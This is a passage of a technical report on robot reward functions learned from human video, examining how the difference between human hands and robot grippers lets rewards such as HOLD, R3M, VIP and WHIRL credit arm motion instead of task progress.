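# Rewards learned from human video and the difference in appearance between human hands and robot grippers

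## How robots are rewarded from human video, and why a different arm matters

In robotics, a reward function is a rule that scores each situation a robot reaches, with higher scores for situations nearer to the finished task. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements and shifts towards those that brought higher scores. In a simulator, an engineer can write the rule directly because the program holds the exact angle of every cupboard door. A robot in a real kitchen often has only camera images, and it is very hard to write a rule by hand that turns pixels into a score. Researchers therefore train neural networks to produce the score, often on video of people doing the same tasks.

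Almost all of that video shows human hands, while the robot has a metal arm and, in most laboratories, a two-fingered gripper. A network that learned to assign scores from such video may respond to the presence, look or motion of a hand instead of the state of the task. This reliance is the hand shortcut, which *Ag2Manip* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists among the main obstacles to using human video for robots.

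### Why the video yields a reward and not a list of movements

Human video is cheap because so much of it already exists. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) uses clips from Ego4D and Epic-Kitchens, two public collections of first-person footage. The first release of Ego4D alone contained about 3,000 hours. Robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through the task. They are expensive and often cover only some of the situations the robot will meet.

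To copy a demonstration directly, a robot needs a command for each instant, specifying where to move the wrist and how far to close the fingers. Human video shows only the visible results of such actions. One option is to estimate the hand's pose in each frame and convert it into robot commands. However, according to *Motion Tracks* (2025), a paper on learning from mixed human and robot data, replaying a tracked hand path on a robot may fail because hands and robot end-effectors (the parts that touch objects, such as grippers) differ in size and shape. Other methods extract only a reward signal from the video. The reward measures how far the task has progressed in the scene, and the robot learns by trial which of its own commands advance the task. For this to work, the reward has to depend on the scene and not on the body acting in it.

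### Progress rewards and goal-distance rewards

The simplest learned reward estimates progress. Take a clip that starts when a task starts and stops when it is complete, number its frames from 0 to $T$, and train a network $f$ so that for each image $o_t$

$$f(o_t) \approx \frac{t}{T}.$$

The first frame of a clip gets the label 0, the last gets 1, and frame $t$ gets $t/T$, so nobody has to annotate the frames in between. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, trained a progress reward of this kind, which takes a single image as input. A similar method gives a reward of −1 for every remaining frame, so the value of a frame is $V(o_t) = -(T-t)$. Within one clip, either quantity can be computed from the other, since $V/T + 1 = t/T$.

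Both treat elapsed time as a stand-in for progress, but people don't always work efficiently. Suppose someone reaches for a cup, stops for 200 frames to answer a question, and then lifts it. Under the frame-counting version, every image before the pause is worth 200 points less than the same image in an uninterrupted clip. Verghese and Atkeson object to the whole family of methods because hesitations and interruptions lower the value of everything that came before them.

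A goal-distance reward asks for a picture of the finished task. An encoder $F$ is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The reward compares the embedding of the current image with that of a goal image $g$:

$$R(o_t, g) = -\lVert F(o_t) - F(g) \rVert_2.$$

The value is 0 when the two embeddings coincide and falls as they move apart. One encoder can serve many tasks, because a new task needs only a new goal image. The quality of the reward then depends on the encoder. If the embedding mostly records where an arm is, the reward will mostly measure whether the arm is in the right place.

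### Time-contrastive training

A common way to get a suitable encoder from video again uses nothing but time. Training draws three frames in order from one clip, $i < j < k$, and a fourth frame $l$ from a different clip. Write $z$ for their embeddings and $S$ for similarity, which Li and colleagues take to be the negative distance from the formula above. The time-contrastive loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)} + e^{S(z_i,z_k)} + e^{S(z_i,z_l)}}.$$

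The fraction is large when frame $i$ lies close to $j$ and far from both $k$ and $l$. If all three distances equal 1, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.10. If training moves $j$ to a distance of 0.5 and pushes $k$ out to 3 and $l$ to 4, the fraction rises to about 0.90 and the loss drops to about 0.11. Repeated over many clips, this draws neighbouring frames together and spreads distant ones apart, so that a finished task ends up far from its beginning, with the middle in between. (A different objective, temporal cycle-consistency, matches frames across clips that show the same stage of a task.)

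The formula has no term for objects. An encoder that recorded only the height of a hand would satisfy the part of the loss involving $i$, $j$ and $k$ on any clip in which the hand rises steadily. The frame from the other clip does little to prevent this, because the colour of the kitchen wall can be enough to tell two clips apart.

### What differs between a hand and a gripper

Robotics papers often use the term "embodiment gap", where embodiment means the body that performs the task. The term covers several differences, and removing one can leave the others.

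The most obvious difference is how the hand looks. The robot has metal and plastic where the human has skin, five fingers and a sleeve, so the network has to score images unlike any in its training set. The hand and the gripper also block different parts of the scene. Fingers closed around a cup cover much of it, while a parallel gripper may leave most of the cup visible but block the camera's view with its wrist. Chang and colleagues treat this occlusion as a separate problem from the visual mismatch. *MimicDroid* (2025), a method for teaching humanoid robots from videos of people at play, groups body appearance and occlusion patterns together as a visual gap. In this report, "appearance gap" also covers both.

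A gripper can reproduce a hand's motion, though not its appearance. If a robot arm follows the same path as a hand, a reward that tracks the path will respond to both in much the same way, provided it detects the gripper. Chang and colleagues point out that a hand's approach towards an object is a useful reward signal, because it shows progress before the object moves. But the signal continues even when the hand misses the object.

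The action gap is the difference in how human and robot bodies can move and grasp, and it would remain even if the robot's hand looked human. *ImMimic* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) separates this gap from the visual shift and attributes it to body structure and physical constraints. The researchers mounted four end-effectors on the same arm: two two-fingered grippers, a four-fingered hand and a five-fingered hand. They then compared the robot's movements with human movements converted to each device. The human-like hands did not necessarily come closer to the human movements, because the way a hand is mounted and the reach of the arm also matter.

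*ART* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures the action gap separately from appearance. Its system takes a point cloud of an object, with the region a person would touch marked on it. A parallel-jaw gripper that used the human region directly succeeded in 58.3% of real trials. After a network adapted the region to the gripper, success rose to 86.5%, over 480 trials with 12 objects. People tend to touch a continuous patch of surface, whereas a gripper often needs a pair of opposed points. *Imitating What Works* (2026) likewise finds that human video is suited to teaching motion after the grasp, but not the grasp itself when the end-effector is unlike a hand.

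The action gap affects the reward as well as the robot's movements. A robot may have to approach a cup by a path that no person would take, and Li and colleagues note that a model trained on human video can then mark the robot's best path as wrong. Editing the hand out of the video would not fix this problem.

### Lifting a cup

An invented example shows how these differences lead to errors. A person lifts a cup in a five-frame clip, and their hand is already around the cup when the clip begins. The hand and the cup both have heights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 across the frames, and the progress labels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

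Three rewards fit these labels exactly. The first divides the cup's height by 4. The second does the same with the height of any visible end-effector, human or mechanical. The third does the same with the height of a recognisably human hand, and returns 0 if the image contains none. The table gives each reward's final score in the training clip and in two robot trials.

| Trial | Reward from cup height | Reward from end-effector motion | Reward from a visible human hand |
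|---|---|---|---|
| Person lifts the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gripper rises without the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gripper lifts the cup | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The motion reward gives full credit to a gripper that rises empty, while the human-hand reward gives none to a gripper that has completed the task. Both errors occur because the three heights are identical in the training clip, so the labels cannot determine which height the network uses.

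A real network is likely to mix its cues. Let the weights be $\alpha$ on end-effector motion, $\beta$ on the visible human hand and $\gamma$ on the cup, with $\alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$. The mixture predicts $t/4$ on the training clip for any choice of weights, so the training error is always zero. The empty gripper finishes with a score of $\alpha$, and the gripper with the cup finishes with $\alpha + \gamma$, or $1 - \beta$. So $\alpha$ is the false credit and $\beta$ is the missing credit, and a single reward can have both errors. The margin between a real lift and an empty one is $\gamma$, the weight on the cup. More clips of successful lifting would not change these results, but clips in which a hand rises and the cup stays behind would. People who film themselves cooking seldom record such clips.

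Verghese and Atkeson observed a real case much like this one. They trained a robot arm with rewards from VIP, a goal-distance encoder that other researchers had trained on first-person human video. In one episode the robot missed the handle of a microwave and pulled back anyway. The door never moved, yet VIP still gave the episode some positive reward. VIP also recognised a successful episode correctly, so checking only successes would not have revealed the problem. In a cloth-folding run the robot learned to skip the grasp, move its gripper straight to the far corner and stop there. The goal image for that task showed the robot's own gripper above the stacked corners, so the arm's unfamiliar appearance cannot be the whole explanation. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that the reward tracked the robot's position rather than the fold. That matches the motion column of the table, although neither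 episode proves that the error came from human hands in the training video.

### Spearman rank correlation and its blind spot

Training a robot with each candidate reward is slow, so researchers often test the reward on recorded trials first. The usual measure is Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings. Rank the frames by time, rank them again by predicted reward, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the two ranks of frame $t$. For $n$ frames without ties,

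$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. In the cup clip, $n$ is 5 and the denominator is 120. The predictions rise in every frame, so all the differences are zero and $\rho = 1$. If the predictions for the second and third frames were swapped, the squared differences would sum to 2 and $\rho$ would be 0.9.

In the robot trials, when the gripper lifts the cup, the mixed reward in frame $t$ is $(1-\beta)\,t/4$. This rises steadily for any $\beta$ below 1, so $\rho$ is again 1, even if the final score is a tenth of what it should be. Chang and colleagues note that the measure depends on relative order and ignores magnitude. At $\beta = 1$ the reward is flat, which leaves nothing to rank, and *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot reward models, assigns such constant predictions a score of zero.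 In practice noise would hide a very slight rise too, so heavy dependence on the look of a hand does tend to lower the score on robot video. Dependence on motion does not lower it, because a successful robot trial contains the same upward movement as the human one, and a reward with all its weight on $\alpha$ scores 1.

A trial with an empty gripper would expose the shortcut, but correlation with time is the wrong test for that trial. The correct reward stays at zero throughout, while the faulty one rises and would score $\rho = 1$. Evaluators sensibly leave failed trials out of the measure, but this also removes the cases that could reveal the shortcut. Li and colleagues computed the correlation for *Ag2Manip* on expert trajectories only.

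RoboValue shows that current models can order the frames of successful trials well and still do poorly at detecting lost progress or failure. TOPReward-32B, which uses a vision-language model to judge how likely it is that the task is complete, scored 93.59 out of 100 for ordering frames. The benchmark also plays each recording forwards and then backwards, so the value should fall in the second half. TOPReward-32B scored 25.32 on this test because its values tended to keep rising while the task was being undone. When Liu and colleagues paired successful episodes with failed ones, it gave the success the higher final score in 59.81% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. RynnValue-4B scored lower for ordering frames, at 73.19, but put the success ahead in 82.12% of pairs. Choosing between the two by rank correlation would therefore select the model that is worse at telling success from failure.

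Reverse playback can expose a reward that merely rises with elapsed time, but not one that relies on the hand shortcut. When the cup clip runs backwards, the hand comes down together with the cup, so the mixed reward falls as it should for every choice of weights. Detecting the shortcut requires trials in which the end-effector moves as it should but the object does not, and learned rewards have a poor record in such trials. *Dream2Reward* (2026) reports that many failed robot attempts reach a state that looks late in the task before a drop or a stall, and that progress rewards often stay high at that point. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models gave too much reward to poor execution and to behaviour that only mimicked completion, and the paper attributes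 this to training data with too few failures. Neither result isolates the human hand as the cause, but collections of human video contain mostly successes, so they have the same shortage of failures.

A better test scores failures separately. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes rank correlation on clean successes, then checks whether the final value of each successful or failed trial falls on the correct side of a 0.9 threshold. A reward that depends partly on the hand can still pass this test. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the real lift ends at 1 and the empty one at 0.5, so the threshold classifies both correctly. But a robot in training would still collect half the reward for raising an empty gripper. Verghese and Atkeson think this kind of partial credit made their VIP-trained policies deteriorate, as the robot came to perform the motions of a task without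 completing it.

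## Human-video rewards used on robots without correction: HOLD, R3M and VIP

The simplest answer to the hand shortcut is to leave the hands in the video and train on footage of many people. A network trained on footage of one person may come to depend on the appearance of that person's forearm. If the people, sleeves, rooms and lighting vary enough, no single appearance predicts progress, and the network may treat a robot arm as another unusual arm. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, compare this to domain randomization, in which engineers vary a simulator's visual and physical settings during training so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range covered. They also point out that a pushed object obeys the same physics whoever pushes it.

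This argument is mainly about appearance. In the cup example, variety among hands should lower $\beta$, the weight on a visibly human hand. There is no reason for it to lower $\alpha$, the weight on the motion of any end-effector, because the hand and the object still move together in most clips.

### HOLD: learning a distance from short clips

Alakuijala and colleagues trained their method, HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), on Something-Something v2, a crowd-sourced collection of 220,847 clips in 174 action classes, such as moving one object closer to another. The clips average four seconds, and most were filmed with handheld devices. HOLD's own training doesn't use the class labels, but the researchers' preferred regression network had already learned to classify these clips before they adapted it.

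The researchers wanted to learn a distance $d(s,g)$ between a current image $s$ and a goal image $g$ that reflects how many time steps an expert would need to get from $s$ to $g$. They tried two ways of learning it.

HOLD-R predicts the number of steps directly. Training takes a frame $s_t$ and a frame $s_{t+\delta}$ from later in the same clip, and minimises

$$\left(d(s_t, s_{t+\delta}) - \delta\right)^2.$$

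Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a clip of average length, 45 frames, gives 990 training pairs. The order of the two images matters, so HOLD-R can represent changes that take longer in one direction than the other. For example, dropping a cup takes less time than picking it up again.

HOLD-C uses time-contrastive training instead. For a frame $s$, a frame $s_p$ within 0.2 seconds of it and a frame $s_n$ more than 0.4 seconds away, the encoder $f$ should satisfy

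$$\lVert f(s)-f(s_p)\rVert_2^2 + m < \lVert f(s)-f(s_n)\rVert_2^2,$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.2. The distance $d(s,g)$ is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two embeddings. It is the same in both directions, so HOLD-C can't represent the difference between dropping and lifting.

HOLD-R's time estimates are rough. On held-out human clips about four seconds long, the version used on robots was off by 1.54 seconds on average. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because the distances only need to put states in the right order. If a robot is half as fast as a person, every distance doubles and the order stays the same.

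That argument holds only if the order is right for every state the robot can reach. Those states include some that human video seldom shows, such as an arm in its final position beside an object that has not moved.

### From distance to reward

HOLD's reward after each step is

$$r = -\frac{\max\left(0,\; d(s_{t+1},g) - d(g,g)\right)}{c}.$$

Subtracting $d(g,g)$ makes the reward zero at the goal. This is necessary because some people in the clips sit idle after finishing, so HOLD-R may predict a positive distance from the goal image to itself. The constant $c$ keeps the reward small. For HOLD-R on the pushing task, $c$ is 45, which gives the starting state a reward of about −1/3.

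In the main experiments, the researchers added a sparse task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which the simulator computes from the object's true position. The scaling is meant to keep the learned reward from overriding this sparse reward. A robot that moves its arm to the right place but leaves the object behind can gain at most about a third of a point per step over its starting state, while a robot that succeeds gains that third plus a full point. The learned reward therefore mostly has to bring the arm to a place where it might succeed by accident, and the sparse reward can then reinforce the successful behavior.

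### HOLD on simulated robots

A robot arm learned five simulated tasks: pushing a puck to a target, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, pushing a cup forward and turning a tap. It learned each task separately from camera images, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

On the pushing task, the robot reached a return (total reward over an episode) of 80 after 80,000 steps with HOLD-C and the sparse reward together, but needed 800,000 steps with the sparse reward alone. On drawer opening, it reached a return of 145 after 150,000 steps with both rewards, but had not reached that return after 2.75 million steps with the sparse reward alone. The reported speed-ups of 10 times and more than 18 times come from these results.

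The other three tasks are less informative, because the sparse reward alone was enough to learn them quickly. Learning was only slightly faster even with a reward computed from the exact positions of the robot and objects. Both versions of HOLD still improved on the sparse reward, and adaptation took 12,000 to 18,000 steps.

The robot tasks were also rare in the training video. Alakuijala and colleagues found only three clips that roughly matched pushing the puck. In one, a person pulls a baseball cap across a surface, and in the other two, people bring a bottle cap towards the camera. No clip showed anyone turning a tap. HOLD therefore generalized to unfamiliar tasks as well as to an unfamiliar arm.

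When the researchers removed the sparse reward, the robot failed the pushing task. It quickly learned to put its end-effector where the goal image showed it, but ignored the puck. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that the parts of a scene the robot controls directly are highly predictive of elapsed time, so a distance function can easily give them too much weight, which is the error that $\alpha$ describes.

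Drawer opening had a similar problem. With a single goal image, the robot got stuck matching the arm's final position. The researchers solved this by adding an intermediate goal image showing the gripper at the handle, and the 18-fold speed-up depends on this addition. With the extra image, HOLD-R alone did about as well as the sparse reward alone.

Closing the drawer did work without any sparse reward, in 22,000 steps. This task may be easier for a reward that follows the arm, because the gripper has to push the drawer in to reach its final position, whereas in a task with a puck it can reach its final position without moving the puck.

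Even in these failures, HOLD guided a metal arm to the correct place, so the robot's unfamiliar look did not make the reward useless. But the goal image came from the robot's own camera, so HOLD could compare two pictures of a robot without having to match a gripper to a hand. A progress reward that takes a single image has no goal image to compare it with.

### R3M: an encoder that became a reward

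Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) built *R3M*, an image encoder for roboticists to download and reuse. They trained it on Ego4D clips with the time-contrastive loss given earlier, a penalty that keeps the embedding compact, and a network that scores whether the change between a clip's first image and a later one completes a written description. They trained the network so that its score rises during the clip and is higher for the correct description than for one from another clip. To score "putting the apple on the plate", the embedding has to contain information about the apple and the plate, so this part of the training favours objects, which nothing in HOLD does.

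Nair and colleagues tested R3M only with imitation learning and left rewards to future work. They trained a small network to copy demonstrated actions, using R3M's embedding and the robot's joint readings as input. In a real apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, a robot using R3M succeeded in 56% of trials across five tasks, compared with 24% using CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions.

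Alakuijala and colleagues computed a goal-distance reward from R3M's embeddings on both of their harder tasks and found that HOLD-C worked better. R3M too needed the sparse reward to solve the tasks fully, and an intermediate goal image for the drawer task.

An encoder's success at imitation is weak evidence that it will work well as a reward. In imitation, the small network learns from robot demonstrations which parts of the embedding to ignore. A reward based on Euclidean distance uses every part, including any that record the position of the arm.

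### VIP: training the distance as a value

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, designed VIP from the start to supply rewards. They used the same network architecture and processed Ego4D data as R3M (about 72,000 clips and 4.3 million frames), but no written descriptions.

VIP starts from the frame-counting value described earlier, which charges 1 for every remaining step. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the embeddings of frame $t$ and the last frame. In the form given by the researchers' pseudocode, training minimises

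$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[D_0] + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,1+\gamma D_{t+1}-D_t}\right],$$

where $\gamma = 0.98$ slightly discounts later steps. The first term pulls the start of the clip towards its end. The second is large when a frame is not far enough behind the next one. If $D_t$ is 10 and $D_{t+1}$ is 9, the exponential is about 0.84. If the two distances are the other way round, it is about 6.05. The two terms together encourage a distance that falls smoothly as the clip goes on. Like the time-contrastive loss, the formula has no term for objects.

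The reward for a robot's step is the reduction in distance to the goal image:

$$R_t = \lVert\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert_2 - \lVert\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert_2,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Over an episode these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so any detour cancels out. HOLD instead charges the robot for every step it spends away from the goal. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried the step-by-step difference and found that it worked worse for them.

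Ma and colleagues first tested VIP in a simulated kitchen, on 12 tasks seen from three camera angles. A planner proposed 32 short action sequences at a time, ran them in the simulator, and scored each by the embedding distance at its end. With VIP's reward, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it made more proposals per step. With the other encoders, including R3M, it often did worse when it had more proposals to choose from. Ma and colleagues suggest that those encoders' rewards contain many false optima, which a stronger planner is better at finding.

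The researchers then trained the robot with reinforcement learning in the same kitchen, and it reached a 40% success rate with VIP's reward. With a sparse reward it never succeeded, even when the researchers gave it the simulator's true state instead of images. The comparison shows that the robot badly needed guidance, but a reward that only led the gripper to the right area might also do better than 0%.

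Two other measurements, the robot's and the object's distances from their goal poses, bear more directly on what VIP tracks. Both tended to fall during planning with VIP. This is evidence that more than the arm was moving into place, but it doesn't fully separate the object's progress from the arm's, because an arm moving to its goal pose beside an open door may pull the door open on the way.

Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with a hand-written reward based on the true state. The two correlated strongly on 8 of the 12 tasks from at least one camera angle, with $R^2$ as high as 0.95. But the hand-written reward included the robot's own pose and a bonus for approaching the object, so part of that correlation could come from VIP's reward tracking the arm.

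### VIP on a real robot

For the real-robot tests, Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations per task by physically guiding the arm, except for the drawer task, where they used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. They compared plain imitation, which gives every demonstrated action the same weight, with reward-weighted imitation, which gives more weight to actions with higher VIP or R3M rewards. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

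| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

VIP's reward clearly helped, even with so few trials. It identified useful moments in the demonstrations, such as gripping the edge of the towel. But three of the four tasks had only successful demonstrations, and the robot never explored while the reward scored its attempts. A policy that copies recorded actions has little opportunity to learn that hovering over the goal also earns reward. As with HOLD, the goal images showed the robot's own workspace. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested VIP only with goals from the same domain as the robot's images.

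### Does a gain over sparse reward show that the hand is ignored?

As a baseline for HOLD, Alakuijala and colleagues built a reward from the raw pixel difference between the current image and the goal image. This reward uses no human video and does not represent objects or hands. Added to the sparse reward, it still taught the pushing task faster than the sparse reward alone, so an added reward can speed up learning without distinguishing an arm from a puck. HOLD was much faster than the pixel reward, and the pixel reward did not reliably teach the robot to open the drawer, so the human video did contribute something. Neither comparison shows how much of that contribution concerned the object.

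The comparison between R3M and VIP also weakens the argument from diverse data. Both encoders were trained on the same processed human video, and they performed about equally in Ma and colleagues' imitation tests, with success rates of 55.9% for R3M and 53.6% for VIP. But VIP worked far better as a reward. Two other encoders trained on Ego4D with different objectives also fell well short of VIP in the planning test. Diverse video may be necessary for a reward that transfers, but the training objective clearly matters too.

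Better ordering of human frames did not lead to better robot training either. For both HOLD-R and HOLD-C, the network that did best on the robot had a lower Spearman correlation on held-out human clips than another network that did worse on the robot (0.62 versus 0.66 for HOLD-C). Alakuijala and colleagues conclude that scores on human data do not predict performance on a robot.

A rising success rate can conceal a fault in the reward. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task with a distractor that the robot could open by mistake. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose under Robometer, a learned visual reward, while only successes rose under a reward based on the true state. The wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer. The experiment did not include HOLD, R3M or VIP, but their published success rates could hide the same problem.

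A proper test would keep the task state fixed, for example by leaving the puck in place, and record how much the reward changes when an experimenter moves the arm, swaps its gripper or paints the arm out of the image. The reverse test would keep the arm still and move the puck. Both tests would be easy to run in a simulator. No published analysis of HOLD, R3M or VIP appears to include either test or a map of which pixels drive the reward. The closest work is *Human-oriented Representation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Huo, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which includes saliency maps of R3M on robot scenes. Such maps show which parts of an image influence an encoder, but not whether the encoded distance to a goal image depends on the arm or the object.

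### Later results with R3M and VIP

Huo and colleagues also tried to improve R3M by training it further on human video to recognise when an object changes state and to locate hands and objects. Average imitation success rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in each of three simulated environments, although performance on some tasks got worse. This modest gain came from teaching the encoder more about hands.

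Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Human-Robot Domain Discrepancy in Visual Pre-training for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that encoders trained on human video do not extract the same meaning from robot video. They used 56,000 pairs of videos in which a person and a teleoperated robot do the same task. They kept the embedding of each human video fixed and trained small added layers to bring the embedding of the paired robot video close to it. With R3M and one other encoder, this raised average policy success by over 7%. The result suggests that training on diverse human video had not fully removed the mismatch between human and robot embeddings. However, the adapted encoders had also learned from tens of thousands of robot videos, so the improvement may not come from alignment alone. The researchers also tested only policies, not rewards.

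Li and colleagues later measured both R3M and VIP on robot trajectories for Ag2Manip. In 2026, Verghese and Atkeson tested VIP as a reward by letting a real robot practise with it for 100 episodes per run. The robot's success rate ended lower than it began on all three tasks. In cloth folding it fell from 45% to 8.3%, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 90% for folding a towel. The robots, cameras and demonstrations differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Ma and colleagues had used VIP only to choose among recorded actions, while Verghese and Atkeson's robot could try new movements and keep those that received higher rewards.

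## Erasing both human and robot from the video: WHIRL and an attempt to reproduce it

HOLD, R3M and VIP all leave the hand in the video and rely on training to make the network ignore it. A more direct remedy is to remove the hand from the human video, and to remove the arm from the robot's video before scoring its attempts. In the cup example, the images would then show only the cup rising. This should bring both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero, because the reward can't depend on an end-effector that isn't in the picture.

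Bahl, Gupta and Pathak (2022) built a system called WHIRL around this idea and described it in *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild*. They argue that an agent's effect on its surroundings matters more than how it moves, since movement varies with the body.

### From the hand's path to the robot's first attempt

When the arm is erased, nothing in the edited video changes until the gripper touches something, so an attempt that misses a handle by a centimetre looks the same as one that misses by half a metre. The reward therefore can't guide the arm to the object. WHIRL uses the human hand for this instead, outside the reward.

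A detector finds the hand in each frame of the human video and estimates whether it is touching an object. A second model estimates the wrist's rotation. WHIRL keeps the hand's position at the start of contact, at one or more points along the way, and at the end. It uses a depth camera to convert these into gripper positions. These positions, the wrist rotation, and the times to open and close the gripper form a short list of numbers, $\Psi$.

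When the robot executed $\Psi$ without correction, it succeeded in about 43% of attempts at a drawer task and 40% at a door task. Because the hand and gripper differ, the detectors make errors, and the camera calibration is imperfect, WHIRL searches for a correction $\Delta\Psi$. In each round, the robot tries 30 corrected versions, ranks them by comparing their videos with the human video, and fits a neural network (the task policy) to the 10 best corrections. The next round draws some of its attempts from that network. A second network, the exploration policy, learns from the attempts that changed the scene most, whether or not the change resembled the demonstration.

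### Comparing two videos after removing both bodies

Inpainting fills a masked region of an image with plausible background. A segmentation mask marks the pixels to fill, here those that belong to the hand or robot. Bahl and colleagues labelled about 200 images of their robot to train a network that produces the robot's mask. They then filled the masked regions with a method developed for general video editing, from *Copy-and-Paste Networks for Deep Video Inpainting* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2019).

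The method looks for the missing background in other frames of the same video. It first aligns those frames with the current one. For each missing pixel $(x,y)$ it then gives every other frame $r$ a weight $C^r(x,y)$, which is zero if the mask covers that spot in frame $r$ too. The weights add up to 1 if at least one frame shows the spot. The quantity

$$1 - \sum_r C^r(x,y)$$

is therefore 1 exactly where no frame shows what lies behind the arm. There the network has nothing to copy and has to invent the content from the rest of the image.

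WHIRL passes the edited video to a network trained to recognise actions, which turns the whole clip into one embedding. Let $\Phi$ stand for the inpainting and the embedding together, $V$ for the human video and $R_k$ for the video of the robot's $k$-th attempt. The task policy learns from the attempts with the lowest cost

$$\lVert \Phi(V) - \Phi(R_k) \rVert_2.$$

This cost function compares the robot directly with a person, whereas HOLD and VIP needed a goal image from the robot's own camera. Embedding the whole clip also allows for differences in speed and length. To make the cost function more robust, Bahl and colleagues computed it on several altered copies of each video, with changes such as cropping and blurring.

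The exploration policy uses a separate score, which needs no human video:

$$c_k = \max_{i,j} \lVert \Phi_f(R_{k,i}) - \Phi_f(R_{k,j}) \rVert_2.$$

Here $\Phi_f$ embeds single inpainted frames, and $i$ and $j$ are any two frames of the same attempt. If the erasure is perfect, a high score means the robot moved something.

### Results on drawers and doors

Bahl and colleagues used a mobile robot called Stretch to test WHIRL on 20 tasks outside the laboratory, including turning on a tap and folding a shirt. Their closest comparisons are on opening and closing drawers and doors. The table gives success rates averaged over 30 trials. The last two rows use offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones.

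| Method | Drawer | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Full WHIRL | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| WHIRL without the exploration policy | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| WHIRL without the agent-agnostic objective | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Offline learning with WHIRL's objective | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Offline learning with an ordinary video-embedding reward | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Without the agent-agnostic objective, practice on the drawer raised success only from about 43% to 47%. Bahl and colleagues suspect that the video network responds too strongly to the person and the robot, so that WHIRL selects the wrong attempts. A constant distance between human and robot videos would do no harm, because WHIRL only ranks the robot's attempts against one another. The harm has to come from differences among those attempts, such as how much of the arm is in view. The offline rows point the same way, though the two rewards may also differ in the video network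 they use. (Chang and colleagues later compared inpainted and raw images more directly.)

Bahl and colleagues also sorted drawer attempts into failures, partial successes and full successes, and measured the average cost of each group. In the failures, the robot never touched the drawer. In the partial successes, it opened the wrong drawer or did not fully open or close the right one. The cost fell from failures to partial successes, and fell sharply again for full successes. This is a better check than anything published for HOLD, R3M or VIP, since it includes attempts in which the arm moved and the drawer did not. But we can't tell from averages how often a failed attempt outranked a successful one, and a search that keeps the best 10 of 30 attempts depends on ranking them correctly. The successes also had a cost well above zero, which Bahl and colleagues attribute to noise in the comparison.

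### Rebuilding WHIRL for VIEW

In *VIEW*, Jonnavittula, Parekh and Losey (2024) wanted to compare their own imitation method with WHIRL but found no public implementation. Bahl and colleagues' project page for WHIRL has a section for code and data, but it offers only paired human and robot videos. Jonnavittula and colleagues therefore wrote their own version from the published description, using the same inpainting method and action-recognition model. They used a UR10, an industrial arm, and mostly small household objects such as a mug, an apple and a bottle of mustard.

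The inpainting network failed to remove the robot completely from several frames, even after the researchers fine-tuned it on 400 images of their robot, twice as many as Bahl and colleagues had labelled.

These leftovers corrupted the exploration reward. The robot received high scores for attempts in which no object had moved, and it often settled on positions far from the target. The formula for $c_k$ takes the largest difference between any two frames, so a single bad frame can produce a high score. Suppose an attempt has 100 frames, the object never moves, and a piece of the arm remains visible in one frame. If the embedding of that frame lies 3 units from the others, which are all identical, the score is 3. A second attempt, with clean inpainting, opens a drawer and shifts the embedding by 2 units. It scores 2, so it ranks below the failed attempt.

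An average over all 4,950 pairs of frames would be much less sensitive. It would give the failed attempt 0.06 and the successful one about 1.01, if the drawer is open in half of the frames. With the maximum, inpainting errors can bias the search as well as add random noise. If the inpainter fails more often when the arm is in certain positions, those positions earn high scores, and the exploration policy learns to return to them. Inpainting was supposed to bring $\alpha$ to zero, but the arm's motion earns reward again through the frames where the erasure failed.

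The problem with the task reward was that it scored grasping the object almost as high as finishing the task, so the robot often learned to pick the object up and then stopped improving. Jonnavittula and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but it may be the size of the objects. A drawer front extends well beyond the arm that covers it, while a gripper can hide most of a mug. After the gripper is erased, the inpainter has to reconstruct the mug as well as the background, which may make the end of the task hard to tell from the middle. That would also explain why Bahl and colleagues found a clear difference between partial and full success with drawers.

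### How much the failed reproduction counts against WHIRL

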